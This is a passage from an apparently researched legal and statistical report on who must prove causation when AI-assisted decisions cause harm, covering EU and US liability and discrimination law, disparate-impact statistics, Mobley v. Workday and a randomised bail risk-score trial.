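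Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If the defective AI and a careless radiologist together caused the delay, the company owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of it from the hospital. The company therefore cannot answer the patient's claim by arguing that a person was responsible. It can still argue that the AI made no difference, because Article 13 applies only if the defect was one of the causes. The patient's own negligence can also reduce the compensation.

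The directive also compensates people only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Under the recitals, pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not enough on their own for a claim. The directive therefore probably does not cover a refused loan or job, unless the refusal led to something like a recognised psychiatric injury. In another example, from ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not for money that the agent loses. Other national and EU laws may still cover such losses.

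### National laws

Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. With fewer than four months left, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and twelve countries had drafts, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the international law firm Reed Smith. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament passed a law in October that applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. If a country misses the deadline,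 an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

The national versions may also differ on the burden of proof. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might let more claimants use the presumptions. Countries generally cannot make their rules stricter or looser than the directive's, so judges may have to decide whether the less demanding wording is lawful. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. At a meeting it held in March, business leaders and lawyers warned that inconsistent national laws could increase litigation.

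### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault, but withdrew it in October 2025. The directive could have covered users of AI as well as manufacturers. It could also have covered losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, if national law allowed compensation for them.

Article 4 would have created a presumption about one part of the causal chain:

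```
defendant's fault
   → the AI's output        (the court presumes this link)
      → damage              (the injured person proves this link)
```

The injured person first had to establish that the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage, unless the court presumed the breach because the defendant had withheld evidence. If it was also reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the AI's output, the court would presume that it had. For AI systems in the EU's high-risk category, the presumption would not apply if the defendant showed that the injured person could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it would apply only if the link was excessively difficult for the injured person to prove. As in the Product Liability Directive, the defendant could rebut the presumption without having to identify another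 cause, and no standard of proof was stated for the rebuttal.

Suppose a bank carelessly trained its loan software on corrupted records, and an officer refused a loan after seeing a low score. Article 4 could have helped the applicant connect the corrupted records to the score, but not the score to the refusal. The recitals went further and excluded cases in which an AI only advised a human decision-maker, on the grounds that such damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That reasoning is weak for most pipelines with a reviewer, because even when the officer is easy to identify, it is hard to find out whether the score changed the officer's decision.

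The proposal still has supporters. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but does not set rules for compensating the people harmed. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would do little for someone whose case depends on a reviewer.

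### Shifted burdens in EU equal-treatment law

People who suspect discrimination when they are refused a job or loan may have a stronger claim under EU equal-treatment law. Claimants must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. The presumption concerns the reason for the decision, so the defendant cannot rebut it by proving that nobody used an AI or that the AI worked as its designers intended.

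The European Court of Justice developed this approach in *Danfoss*, a 1989 Danish case. The company paid individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training, and employees could not tell how it calculated them. Men earned on average 6.85% more than women. The court held that when a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less than men on average across a relatively large group of employees, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate, which in practice means explaining how its criteria work. By the same reasoning, an employer whose AI ranks workers for bonuses could not rebut evidence of a similar pay gap by saying that nobody understands the ranking.

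Outsiders often cannot obtain figures like these. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, applied twice for a job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person the company hired. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that a complete refusal to provide information could be one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. Such a refusal may help an applicant who has other evidence, but it does not automatically shift the burden.

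In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, compared with about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said this prevented tampering, which it called common knowledge, but it produced no evidence of tampering. The court held that national judges could count this failure against the company. If they presumed direct discrimination, the company had to prove that its practice was based only on objective reasons unrelated to ethnic origin.

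Under this standard, the defendant must both disprove the alleged cause and prove another explanation for the outcome. Proving that the outcome would have been the same anyway is not enough. If a bank's AI lowers an applicant's score because of ethnic origin, and the officer refuses the application because of both the score and a large unpaid debt, the refusal does not rest exclusively on the debt, even if the debt alone would have been enough. This standard applies to direct discrimination, and the law treats neutral criteria with unequal effects differently.

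### The American "same decision" defence

American law gives more weight to what the defendant would have done anyway. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court held that once the teacher showed that constitutionally protected speech had been a motivating factor, the board could win by proving that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without that speech.

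In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the court extended the defence to sex discrimination at work. An accounting firm had postponed Ann Hopkins's bid for partnership, and some partners had criticised her for not being feminine enough. The leading opinion would have required the firm to show that a legitimate reason had motivated it at the time and would, by itself, have led to the same decision.

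Congress limited the defence in 1991. If an employee proves that sex, race, religion or national origin was a motivating factor in a decision, the employer has broken the law even if it would have made the same decision anyway. An employer that proves it would have done so does not have to pay damages or hire or reinstate the employee, but a court can still declare the decision unlawful and award legal fees. The rule does not extend to all discrimination law. In a 2009 age discrimination case, the Supreme Court kept the burden of proving but-for causation on the employee throughout.

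To use this defence, a defendant must show that the but-for test is not met, meaning that the harm would have happened anyway. An employer whose AI marked down women could do this by proving that the recruiter would still have rejected a particular woman because she lacked a required licence. The best evidence would be that the same recruiter rejected men without the licence before the company bought the AI. A policy that the recruiter rarely followed would be much weaker evidence. In *CHEZ*'s terms, neither kind of evidence would be enough if sex had also influenced the rejection. Different rules apply to claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group.

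### When neither defendant can disprove causation

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail with Charles Summers both fired carelessly in his direction. A pellet hit Summers in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun had fired it. With a probability of 50% for each man, Summers could not show that either had more likely than not caused the injury. The Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof, so each man had to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so each was liable for all the damage.

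The court required each man to prove that he had not caused the injury, most easily by showing that the other had fired the pellet. It argued that defendants are often better placed than the injured person to explain what happened, but these two were not. A stronger basis for the result is the court's argument that both men had been careless and that it would be unfair to leave an innocent person without compensation because they had made the facts impossible to establish.

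A similar case could arise if two companies negligently supplied a hospital with faulty dosing programs and nobody could tell which program set a fatal dose. The case would be different if a faulty AI advised a careful doctor, because *Summers* does not shift the burden to someone who did nothing wrong. It is unclear how far *Summers* helps the plaintiff against the AI's maker when the other possible cause is the doctor's blameless conduct.

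California has not extended this approach to AI in general. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault.

AB 316 therefore makes none of the three demands, and the injured person still has to prove causation. A company that concedes its AI did the damage cannot then defend itself by arguing that the AI acted on its own. It can still argue that nobody used the AI or that the AI did not affect the outcome.

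### Arguments for and against reversal

The main argument for reversing the burden is that the defendant usually holds the evidence. A manufacturer can inspect its model, test results and earlier complaints, while a patient may know only that a scan was wrong. Reversal also gives the manufacturer a reason to keep records and study how reviewers use its product, because failing to collect this evidence would hurt its defense.

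*Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (Hiller and Sewell, 2025) applies this argument to American courts and proposes a rebuttable presumption that an AI system malfunctioned if it is advanced, opaque and used for consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor would then have to explain how the system reached its decisions. English courts currently presume that a computer was working properly.

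Hiller and Sewell propose a presumption of malfunction, not causation, so a vendor could rebut it without any evidence about whether its hiring software affected the recruiter. If the vendor failed to rebut it, a rejected applicant might still have to prove that the malfunction led to the rejection. Hiller and Sewell also derive a presumption of disparate impact from the presumed malfunction, which would help people challenging a pattern of decisions more directly than someone challenging a single decision.

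The argument from access to evidence is weaker when several organisations run the pipeline. The AI's maker may know why the model produced a score but not whether a bank officer read it, while the bank knows more about the officer and less about the model. Reversing the burden against only one of them could make it liable for lacking evidence that the other holds. Courts could reduce this problem by ordering third parties to disclose records, or by reversing the burden on each defendant only for the parts of the pipeline it controls.

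Critics of reversal object that a negative may be impossible to prove. A radiologist may not know whether an AI's "clear" label shortened the search for a tumour, and disclosure won't help if nobody recorded what the radiologist was thinking. The rule would then work like strict liability, meaning liability without fault, but would go further in one respect, because strict liability normally still requires causation. The company would in effect insure patients against harms that its product might not have caused, and it might withdraw a useful product or raise its price.

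How serious this is depends partly on how often the AI is a cause. Suppose 100 patients sue over missed tumours, a defect in the AI caused 30 of the delays, and nobody can tell which. If the patients must prove causation, all of them lose, and 30 wrongly go without compensation. If the company must disprove it, all of them win, and the company wrongly pays 70. Reversal produces fewer wrong verdicts only if the defect caused more than half of the delays. However, a court might reasonably consider it worse to leave an injured patient uncompensated than to make a company pay for a delay its AI did not cause.

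This objection has less force against the Product Liability Directive than against a general reversal, because a patient must show either a defect that typically causes such harm or a likely causal link before a court presumes causation. These conditions are meant to screen out cases in which the AI probably made no difference, but they also exclude some people whom the AI did harm. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker made a related criticism in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), calling the Commission's original proposals half-hearted because they relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He proposed a more comprehensive framework that would also cover algorithmic discrimination. In a 2024 study for the European Parliament, he recommended replacing the planned AI Liability Directive with a regulation on software liability and discussed combining fault-based with strict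 liability. Under strict liability, a refused applicant would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove that the software affected the refusal.

Courts could also divide the loss according to probability. In the example of the 100 patients, the company would pay each patient 30% of the damages. Its total bill would be about right if their losses were similar, but the 30 patients it harmed would receive too little and the other 70 would receive money for harm it did not cause. The Supreme Court of California adopted a version of this idea in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about a drug that many companies had sold in identical form. Each defendant had to pay according to its market share unless it proved it could not have made the drug that caused the injury. Market shares would not show how often reviewers followed an AI's advice, so courts would need another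 way to estimate the probability.

Whether a defendant can prove that the AI did not cause the harm also depends on decisions it made beforehand. A hospital could have radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's result, which would preserve evidence of what they would have concluded unaided. This takes time, and in an emergency the delay might itself cause harm. The case for reversing the burden is therefore stronger against an organisation that could easily have preserved such evidence and chose not to than against one that kept reasonable records that proved inconclusive.

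## Group statistics and disparate impact

If nobody recorded what a reviewer would have decided without the AI system, a defendant can still compare how the pipeline treated different groups. For example, the maker of a hiring tool may argue that the tool did not keep older applicants from getting jobs, because it passes older and younger applicants at almost the same rate. American courts have considered such comparisons for half a century in cases about practices that look neutral but have a disparate impact on a protected group.

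The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina electricity company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs, which excluded far more Black than white workers. The court held that the company's intentions did not matter. In 1991 Congress wrote the steps for proving such a claim into Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The claimant must prove that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the claimant can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. An employer that proves its practice does not cause the disparity does not have to justify the practice.

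### Selection rates, significance and regression

Suppose a hiring tool passes 40 of 100 older applicants and 45 of 100 younger ones to a recruiter. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.89. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, so this tool meets the rule. Four agencies adopted the rule in 1978 for race, sex and ethnic groups. It does not formally cover age, but analysts often apply it to age as well.

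The rule does not account for sample size. A tool that passes 2 of 10 older applicants and 4 of 10 younger ones fails with a ratio of 0.5, although two more passes would make the groups equal. The rule can also miss a large disparity when almost everyone passes. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 99% of Black police officers and cadets and more than 99% of white ones passed a hair drug test. The ratio was close to 1, but Black officers failed about four times as often. A federal appeals court found that the disparity was enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim.

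Statisticians use a significance test to find out how easily chance could explain a gap. They divide the difference between the two rates by the typical size of a chance difference:

z = (0.45 − 0.40) / √[0.425 × 0.575 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 0.7,

where 0.425 is the pass rate for all 200 applicants. Courts usually look for a value of at least two or three. Even if the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large almost half the time. With the same rates and 1,000 applicants in each group, z would be 2.3 and the gap would be statistically significant, although the ratio would still be 0.89.

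Neither measure allows for differences in qualifications. For that, analysts use regression, which estimates how age relates to the outcome among applicants who are alike in other recorded ways. A simple version is

log odds of passing = a + b × older + c × experience + d × qualifications,

where "older" is 1 for older applicants and 0 for the rest. If b is negative, older applicants pass less often than younger ones with the same experience and qualifications.

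Regression can reveal a disparity even when two groups have equal pass rates. Suppose 80 of 100 older applicants are highly qualified, compared with 40 of 100 younger ones. The tool passes half of the highly qualified older applicants, three-quarters of the highly qualified younger ones, and a quarter of everyone else, so 45 people from each group pass.

The result of a regression depends on which factors were recorded. Borhani (2025), in *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial*, warns that hiring databases often leave out experience and skills that managers use in their decisions. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court held that leaving out some factors normally reduces a regression's weight as evidence but doesn't make it inadmissible.

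### What a clean result proves

The first tool met the four-fifths rule and showed no significant disparity, so its maker could truthfully say that it had passed both checks. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide. Analysts usually calculate it on a logarithmic scale:

ln(0.89) ± 1.96 × √(0.60/40 + 0.55/45).

Converted back, the interval runs from about 0.64 to 1.23. The data are compatible with a tool that passes older applicants at less than two-thirds the rate of younger ones, and also with a tool that favours older applicants.

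Finding no significant disparity is weak evidence that none exists when the test would usually miss a real one. With 100 people in each group, a significance test would detect a true ratio of 0.8 only about a quarter of the time. It would also wrongly flag 5% of fair tools. If a ratio of 0.8 and no disparity were equally likely beforehand, a non-significant result would lower the probability of the disparity only from 50% to about 44%.

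A defendant can also make a statistically significant disparity less likely to appear by testing fewer people or splitting the data into small subgroups. Each subgroup may show no significant disparity even when the combined data would.

### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no disparity unless the data contradict this, so a defendant can't use it to prove that there is none. An equivalence test assumes that the disparity is at least as large as some margin, and the defendant has to show that the data contradict this.

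The method is standard in drug regulation. The maker of a generic drug usually has to show that the body absorbs 80% to 125% as much of it as of the original drug. Analysts test the lower and upper limits separately. A defendant accused of disadvantaging older applicants needs only the lower test, because a tool that favours older applicants would not support the claim.

With a margin of 0.8 and a 5% risk of wrongly clearing the tool, the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' pass rates must be above 0.8. If 40 of 100 people pass in one group and 45 of 100 in the other, the interval runs from 0.68 to 1.17, so the tool fails this test. The data are too imprecise to show either that the tool is unfair or that any unfairness is small.

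No test can prove that the ratio is exactly 1, so someone has to decide how small a disparity is small enough. The sample required rises steeply as the margin becomes stricter. The figures below are for a tool that really does treat both groups alike and whose maker wants an 80% chance of proving it:

| Disparity to rule out | Needed in each group if 45% pass | Needed in each group if 5% pass |
|---|---|---|
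| Ratio of 0.80 or lower | 300 | 4,700 |
| Ratio of 0.90 or lower | 1,400 | 21,000 |
| Ratio of 0.95 or lower | 5,700 | 89,000 |

If the true ratio is 0.89, showing that it is above 0.8 at the higher pass rate takes about 1,500 people in each group instead of 300, and no sample can correctly show that it is above 0.9.

The defendant should not choose the margin, especially after seeing the data, because the choice can decide the result. Legislators or regulators should decide how much disparity the law tolerates. If they haven't, a judge should decide before the experts run their analysis. The agencies wrote the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for enforcement, so it should not be the default margin. A ratio of 0.81 satisfies that rule, but if a tool screens a million older applicants and passes younger ones at a rate of 45%, about 85,000 fewer older applicants pass than would at the younger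 rate.

If the margin is strict, a small employer may never have enough applicants to show that a fair tool is fair. The vendor could combine data from many employers, but the combined figures could hide a disparity against older applicants at one employer if the tool favoured them at another.

### Why a balanced total does not clear one stage

Even a large sample can mislead if it covers the wrong stage of the decision process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required employees seeking permanent supervisor posts to pass a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then chose among those who passed, promoting 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates.

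Connecticut argued that the final result, the "bottom line", favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by five votes to four, reasoning that Title VII protects individuals and that promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had excluded. The dissenters replied that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so a court should look at how the whole process treated the group.

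The same thing can happen when a recruiter's choices offset the skew of an AI:

| | 100 older applicants | 100 younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the AI | 40 | 60 |
| Hired by the recruiter | 30 | 30 |

The final hiring rates are identical, but the AI's ratio is 0.67. If it had passed 60 older applicants, 20 more of them would have reached the recruiter. It is harder to say how many of those 20 would have been hired. The recruiter hired three-quarters of the older applicants the AI passed, perhaps to correct for the AI or because it had passed only the strongest ones.

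Conversely, if the AI passed both groups at equal rates and the recruiter then rejected most of the older applicants, the overall results would show a disparity even though the AI had caused none at its own stage. This is one reason Title VII requires claimants to identify the particular practice that causes a disparity, unless the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis. That exception might apply if the recruiter sees the AI's ranking of applicants, because the recruiter's choices may then depend on it.

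### Controls that hide an effect

Adding more factors to a regression does not always make it more reliable. Suppose a tool marks down anyone with a gap in their employment history, and applicants with disabilities are more likely to have one:

| | 100 applicants with a disability | 100 applicants without |
|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 18 of 60 pass (30%) | 6 of 20 pass (30%) |
| No gap | 24 of 40 pass (60%) | 48 of 80 pass (60%) |
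| All applicants | 42% pass | 54% pass |

The tool disadvantages disabled applicants by penalising employment gaps, which are a proxy for disability, meaning a factor that stands in for the protected characteristic. The overall ratio is 0.78, but an analyst who controls for employment gaps will find no difference. The tool's maker could wrongly describe this as proof that disability plays no part.

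Whether to control for gaps in work history depends on the claim. The control is appropriate if a claimant alleges that the tool treats disabled people worse than others with the same work history. If the claim is that penalising gaps excludes disabled people, the control removes the effect in dispute. An employer may still have a good reason for caring about gaps, but under Title VII's steps it would have to prove that reason, and including the control at the first step spares it from doing so.

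### The Apple Card investigation

Public authorities rarely examine an algorithm for bias and clear it, but New York's financial regulator did so in 2021. In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar gaps between spouses. Goldman Sachs issued the card and decided who received credit.

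The New York State Department of Financial Services obtained the bank's records for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression to compare men and women with similar credit characteristics, interviewed staff and examined the bank's policies. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either intentional or through disparate impact. Investigators also looked at individual complaints, and the bank could identify the factors behind the decisions, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. The department criticised the bank's customer service and its lack of transparency with applicants.

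This is much stronger evidence than a vendor's announcement. An outside body with legal powers chose the analysis, and with so many applicants, it was unlikely to miss a large disparity by chance. It also examined individual files, which matters because group statistics alone could not have resolved Heinemeier Hansson's complaint.

The finding's main limitation is the choice of controls. Spouses who share their money can have very different credit records, for example if one holds the accounts and the other is only an authorised user. If wives are more often the authorised users, a model that relies on credit history will give women lower credit limits, and a comparison of people with similar histories will not show it. The finding therefore supports the claim that the bank treated similar credit records alike, but does not show that men and women received similar credit limits. The department's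 summary also omitted the largest remaining difference that the data could rule out, which a reader would need to treat the finding as an equivalence test.

### Why one person was refused

A tool may have rejected a particular applicant because of age even if an equivalence test with a strict margin shows that it passes older and younger applicants at the same rate. For example, it might mark older people down for warehouse jobs and up for office jobs, so that the two errors cancel out in the overall rate. It might also reject an applicant for a reason unrelated to any protected group, such as a misread date on a CV, and group statistics on age would not detect that error.

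A proven disparity is also weak evidence about any one person's outcome. If a tool passes 36 of 100 older applicants and 45 of 100 equally qualified younger ones, it rejects 64 older applicants, about 9 of whom it would have passed at the younger rate. If the skew never helped an older applicant, it changed the result for about 14% of those rejected, but the totals don't show which ones. An individual who had to prove causation from these figures alone would lose, even though the skew had caused about nine rejections.

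### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched American case on these questions, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. Employers use Workday's software to manage hiring, and Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and received only rejections. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the three features in dispute: Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.

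In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied on the number of rejections and their timing, because some had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application. The pattern of rejections, together with Mobley's allegation that Workday had trained its AI on biased data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him automatically. Mobley had to show only plausibility at that stage. Fast rejections suggest automation but do not show bias, since an employer's simple rule about licences or work permits could also produce them.

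In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, known as a collective. Workday objected that employers used its features in different ways. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the court held that these differences did not defeat a claim that one policy had produced a net disparate impact, which statistics could prove. The court left differences between individuals for a later stage.

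The claimants then had to obtain the statistics. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that she found attorney-client privilege protected the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also held that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had already told the claimants to ask Workday instead.

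Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring. She accepted that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value", according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). But one company's workforce is a poor substitute for applicant data from hundreds of employers, and the standard federal workforce report does not group employees by age.

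Lin upheld the order in June. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written for defence lawyers, points out that Workday kept the privilege partly because it had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased. Workday would risk having to disclose the data behind any good test results it cited in its defence. The tests are therefore not evidence for either side at present. Outsiders cannot infer that the results were bad, since a company might keep good results private to protect its lawyers' advice.

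Other rulings have mostly gone against Workday. On 6 March 2026 (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*), Lin ruled on Workday's attempt to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. She held that job applicants, not just employees, may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive). On 22 June she let most of the newly amended claims proceed. These include the allegation that the software uses employment gaps and similar signs as proxies for disability (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). In early July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, the latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeal would not have brought the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

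None of these rulings decides whether the software caused anyone's rejection. On 14 September the claimants asked the court to certify classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed certification and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday's filings contain versions of three of the four denials.

Workday argues that nobody used the AI in most of these cases, since there is "no evidence" that its features scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the collective. That absence of evidence is weak evidence of non-use unless someone has searched the records that would show a score, and employers hold much of that data.

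The company also argues that its features made no difference. According to its filings, the claimants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is sensible in principle because the second group provides a baseline without the AI. But most job applications fail. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday's platform in 2024, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. People who joined a lawsuit over rejections would report mostly rejections from both groups of employers even if the AI had halved older applicants' chances.

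A useful analysis would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at employers that had the AI features on and at employers that had them off. If the ratio of the older applicants' rate to the younger applicants' rate were 0.9 with the features off and 0.7 with them on, that would suggest that the AI caused the extra disparity, unless the two groups of employers differed in other ways. Nobody has presented such an analysis. Workday says that the claimants' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not study age, because the data the claimants obtained did not include it.

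Workday's remaining argument is that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. This is a claim about responsibility, and under *Teal* it would not excuse a screening stage that had its own disparate impact. It is relevant to whether a single trial can settle thousands of cases, which Lin is due to consider on 9 March 2027.

### "Robust causality" and the federal retreat

In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), a civil-rights group alleged that Texas had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mainly Black areas of Dallas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court confirmed that disparate-impact claims are possible under the Fair Housing Act, but it stressed a "robust causality requirement". Because an imbalance alone is not enough, claimants must identify a policy of the defendant and show that it caused the disparity.

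Lower courts disagree about how much this requires. In 2018 one federal appeals court allowed a claim by Latino families against a trailer park that required proof of legal residence, because the rule was likely to exclude far more Latino than other residents. In 2019 another appeals court rejected a challenge to landlords who refused housing vouchers. Most voucher holders in the area were Black, but the court said the landlords' policy had not caused that imbalance. Under the second approach, the maker of a tenant-screening tool could argue that it only passes on existing differences in income or criminal records. The counter-argument is that a disparate-impact claim is about what a practice does with such differences, including ones the defendant did not cause, like the gap in high-school diplomas in the Duke Power case.

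The federal government has withdrawn from much of its disparate-impact enforcement. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil-rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC deleted its guidance on disparate impact from AI and set out to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact rules.

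The president cannot repeal a statute, so private claimants can still sue under Title VII, and *Mobley* has continued. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI even before the order. It had, however, filed a brief supporting Mobley's case. The greater loss may be access to evidence. New York's regulator could demand the records of 400,000 credit applicants, while Mobley's lawyers have spent much of 2026 arguing about who holds the data. State regulators can still investigate, but their powers and interest in disparate impact vary.

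### How the same figures fare under each burden

The burden of proof can reverse the result when the sample is small. Suppose that a court follows the usual statistical conventions. A claimant has to show a significant disparity, while under a reversed burden the defendant has to rule out a ratio of 0.8 or lower:

| Older and younger applicants passed | Can the claimant prove a disparity? | Can the defendant rule out a ratio of 0.8? |
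|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 and 45 of 100 | no | no |
| 450 of 1,000 and 450 of 1,000 | no | yes |
| 400 of 1,000 and 450 of 1,000 | yes | yes |

With the smallest sample, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. In the last row, both sides succeed because the disparity is real but smaller than the margin. The verdict then depends on whether the law tolerates a disparity of that size.

These conventions are stricter than the civil standard of more likely than not. If 40 of 100 older applicants and 45 of 100 younger ones passed, a judge who had no other information and treated all ratios of the two pass rates as about equally plausible beforehand would find it about 76% likely that the tool disadvantages older applicants, and about 74% likely that the ratio is above 0.8. Either side could then meet its burden of proof with figures that a statistician would call inconclusive. Courts mostly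 apply the stricter conventions to group claims, which favours defendants when claimants have the burden and would favour claimants if defendants had it.

The effect of missing data also depends on the legal rule. Under the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies may infer a disparate impact if an employer has not kept the required data, and in EU equal-treatment law an unexplained gap between groups can shift the burden of proof to the employer. Without such a rule, a claimant who cannot obtain the applicant data usually loses. If Workday had to disprove a disparate impact, it would have a strong reason to waive its privilege and collect its customers' data, provided the results were good.

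After a group proves disparate impact, the burden of proof can shift again when individuals ask for money. In *Robinson v. Metro-North* (2001), a federal appeals court explained that each employee must show that the practice affected them, and the employer must then prove that it had a lawful reason for its decision about that person. At this stage the employer needs evidence about the individual case, and a balanced selection rate is not a defense.

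## Randomised trials, and what they say about a single case

Comparing employers that use an AI with employers that don't can mislead, because they may differ in other ways. A randomised trial avoids this by choosing at random the cases in which the reviewer sees the AI's output. With enough cases, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded, so the group without the AI shows what usually happens without it. This is much better evidence of an AI's average effect than a regression on past decisions. But a lawsuit is often about one decision, and even a perfect trial can leave a wide range of possibilities for the AI's effect on that decision.

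### The Dane County trial

When the police arrest someone in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge soon decides whether that person can go home on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or must deposit cash bail. (These officials are court commissioners, but most of the research calls them judges.) The Public Safety Assessment is a risk score meant to help with this decision. It uses the person's age and criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date and of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A second formula, which reflects local policy, turns these ratings into a recommendation. The score is a simple points system, much cruder than a modern AI model, but it has the same role in the decision.

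*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial worked. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated the score for all of them. The judge received a printout with the ratings, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only in even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job, family or past.

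Because staff calculated the score even when the judge did not see it, researchers can pick out the cases in which it recommended cash bail and compare what judges did with and without that advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the counts for 1,891 people at their first hearing in the study:

| Score's recommendation | Judges set cash bail, score not shown | Judges set cash bail, score shown |
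|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

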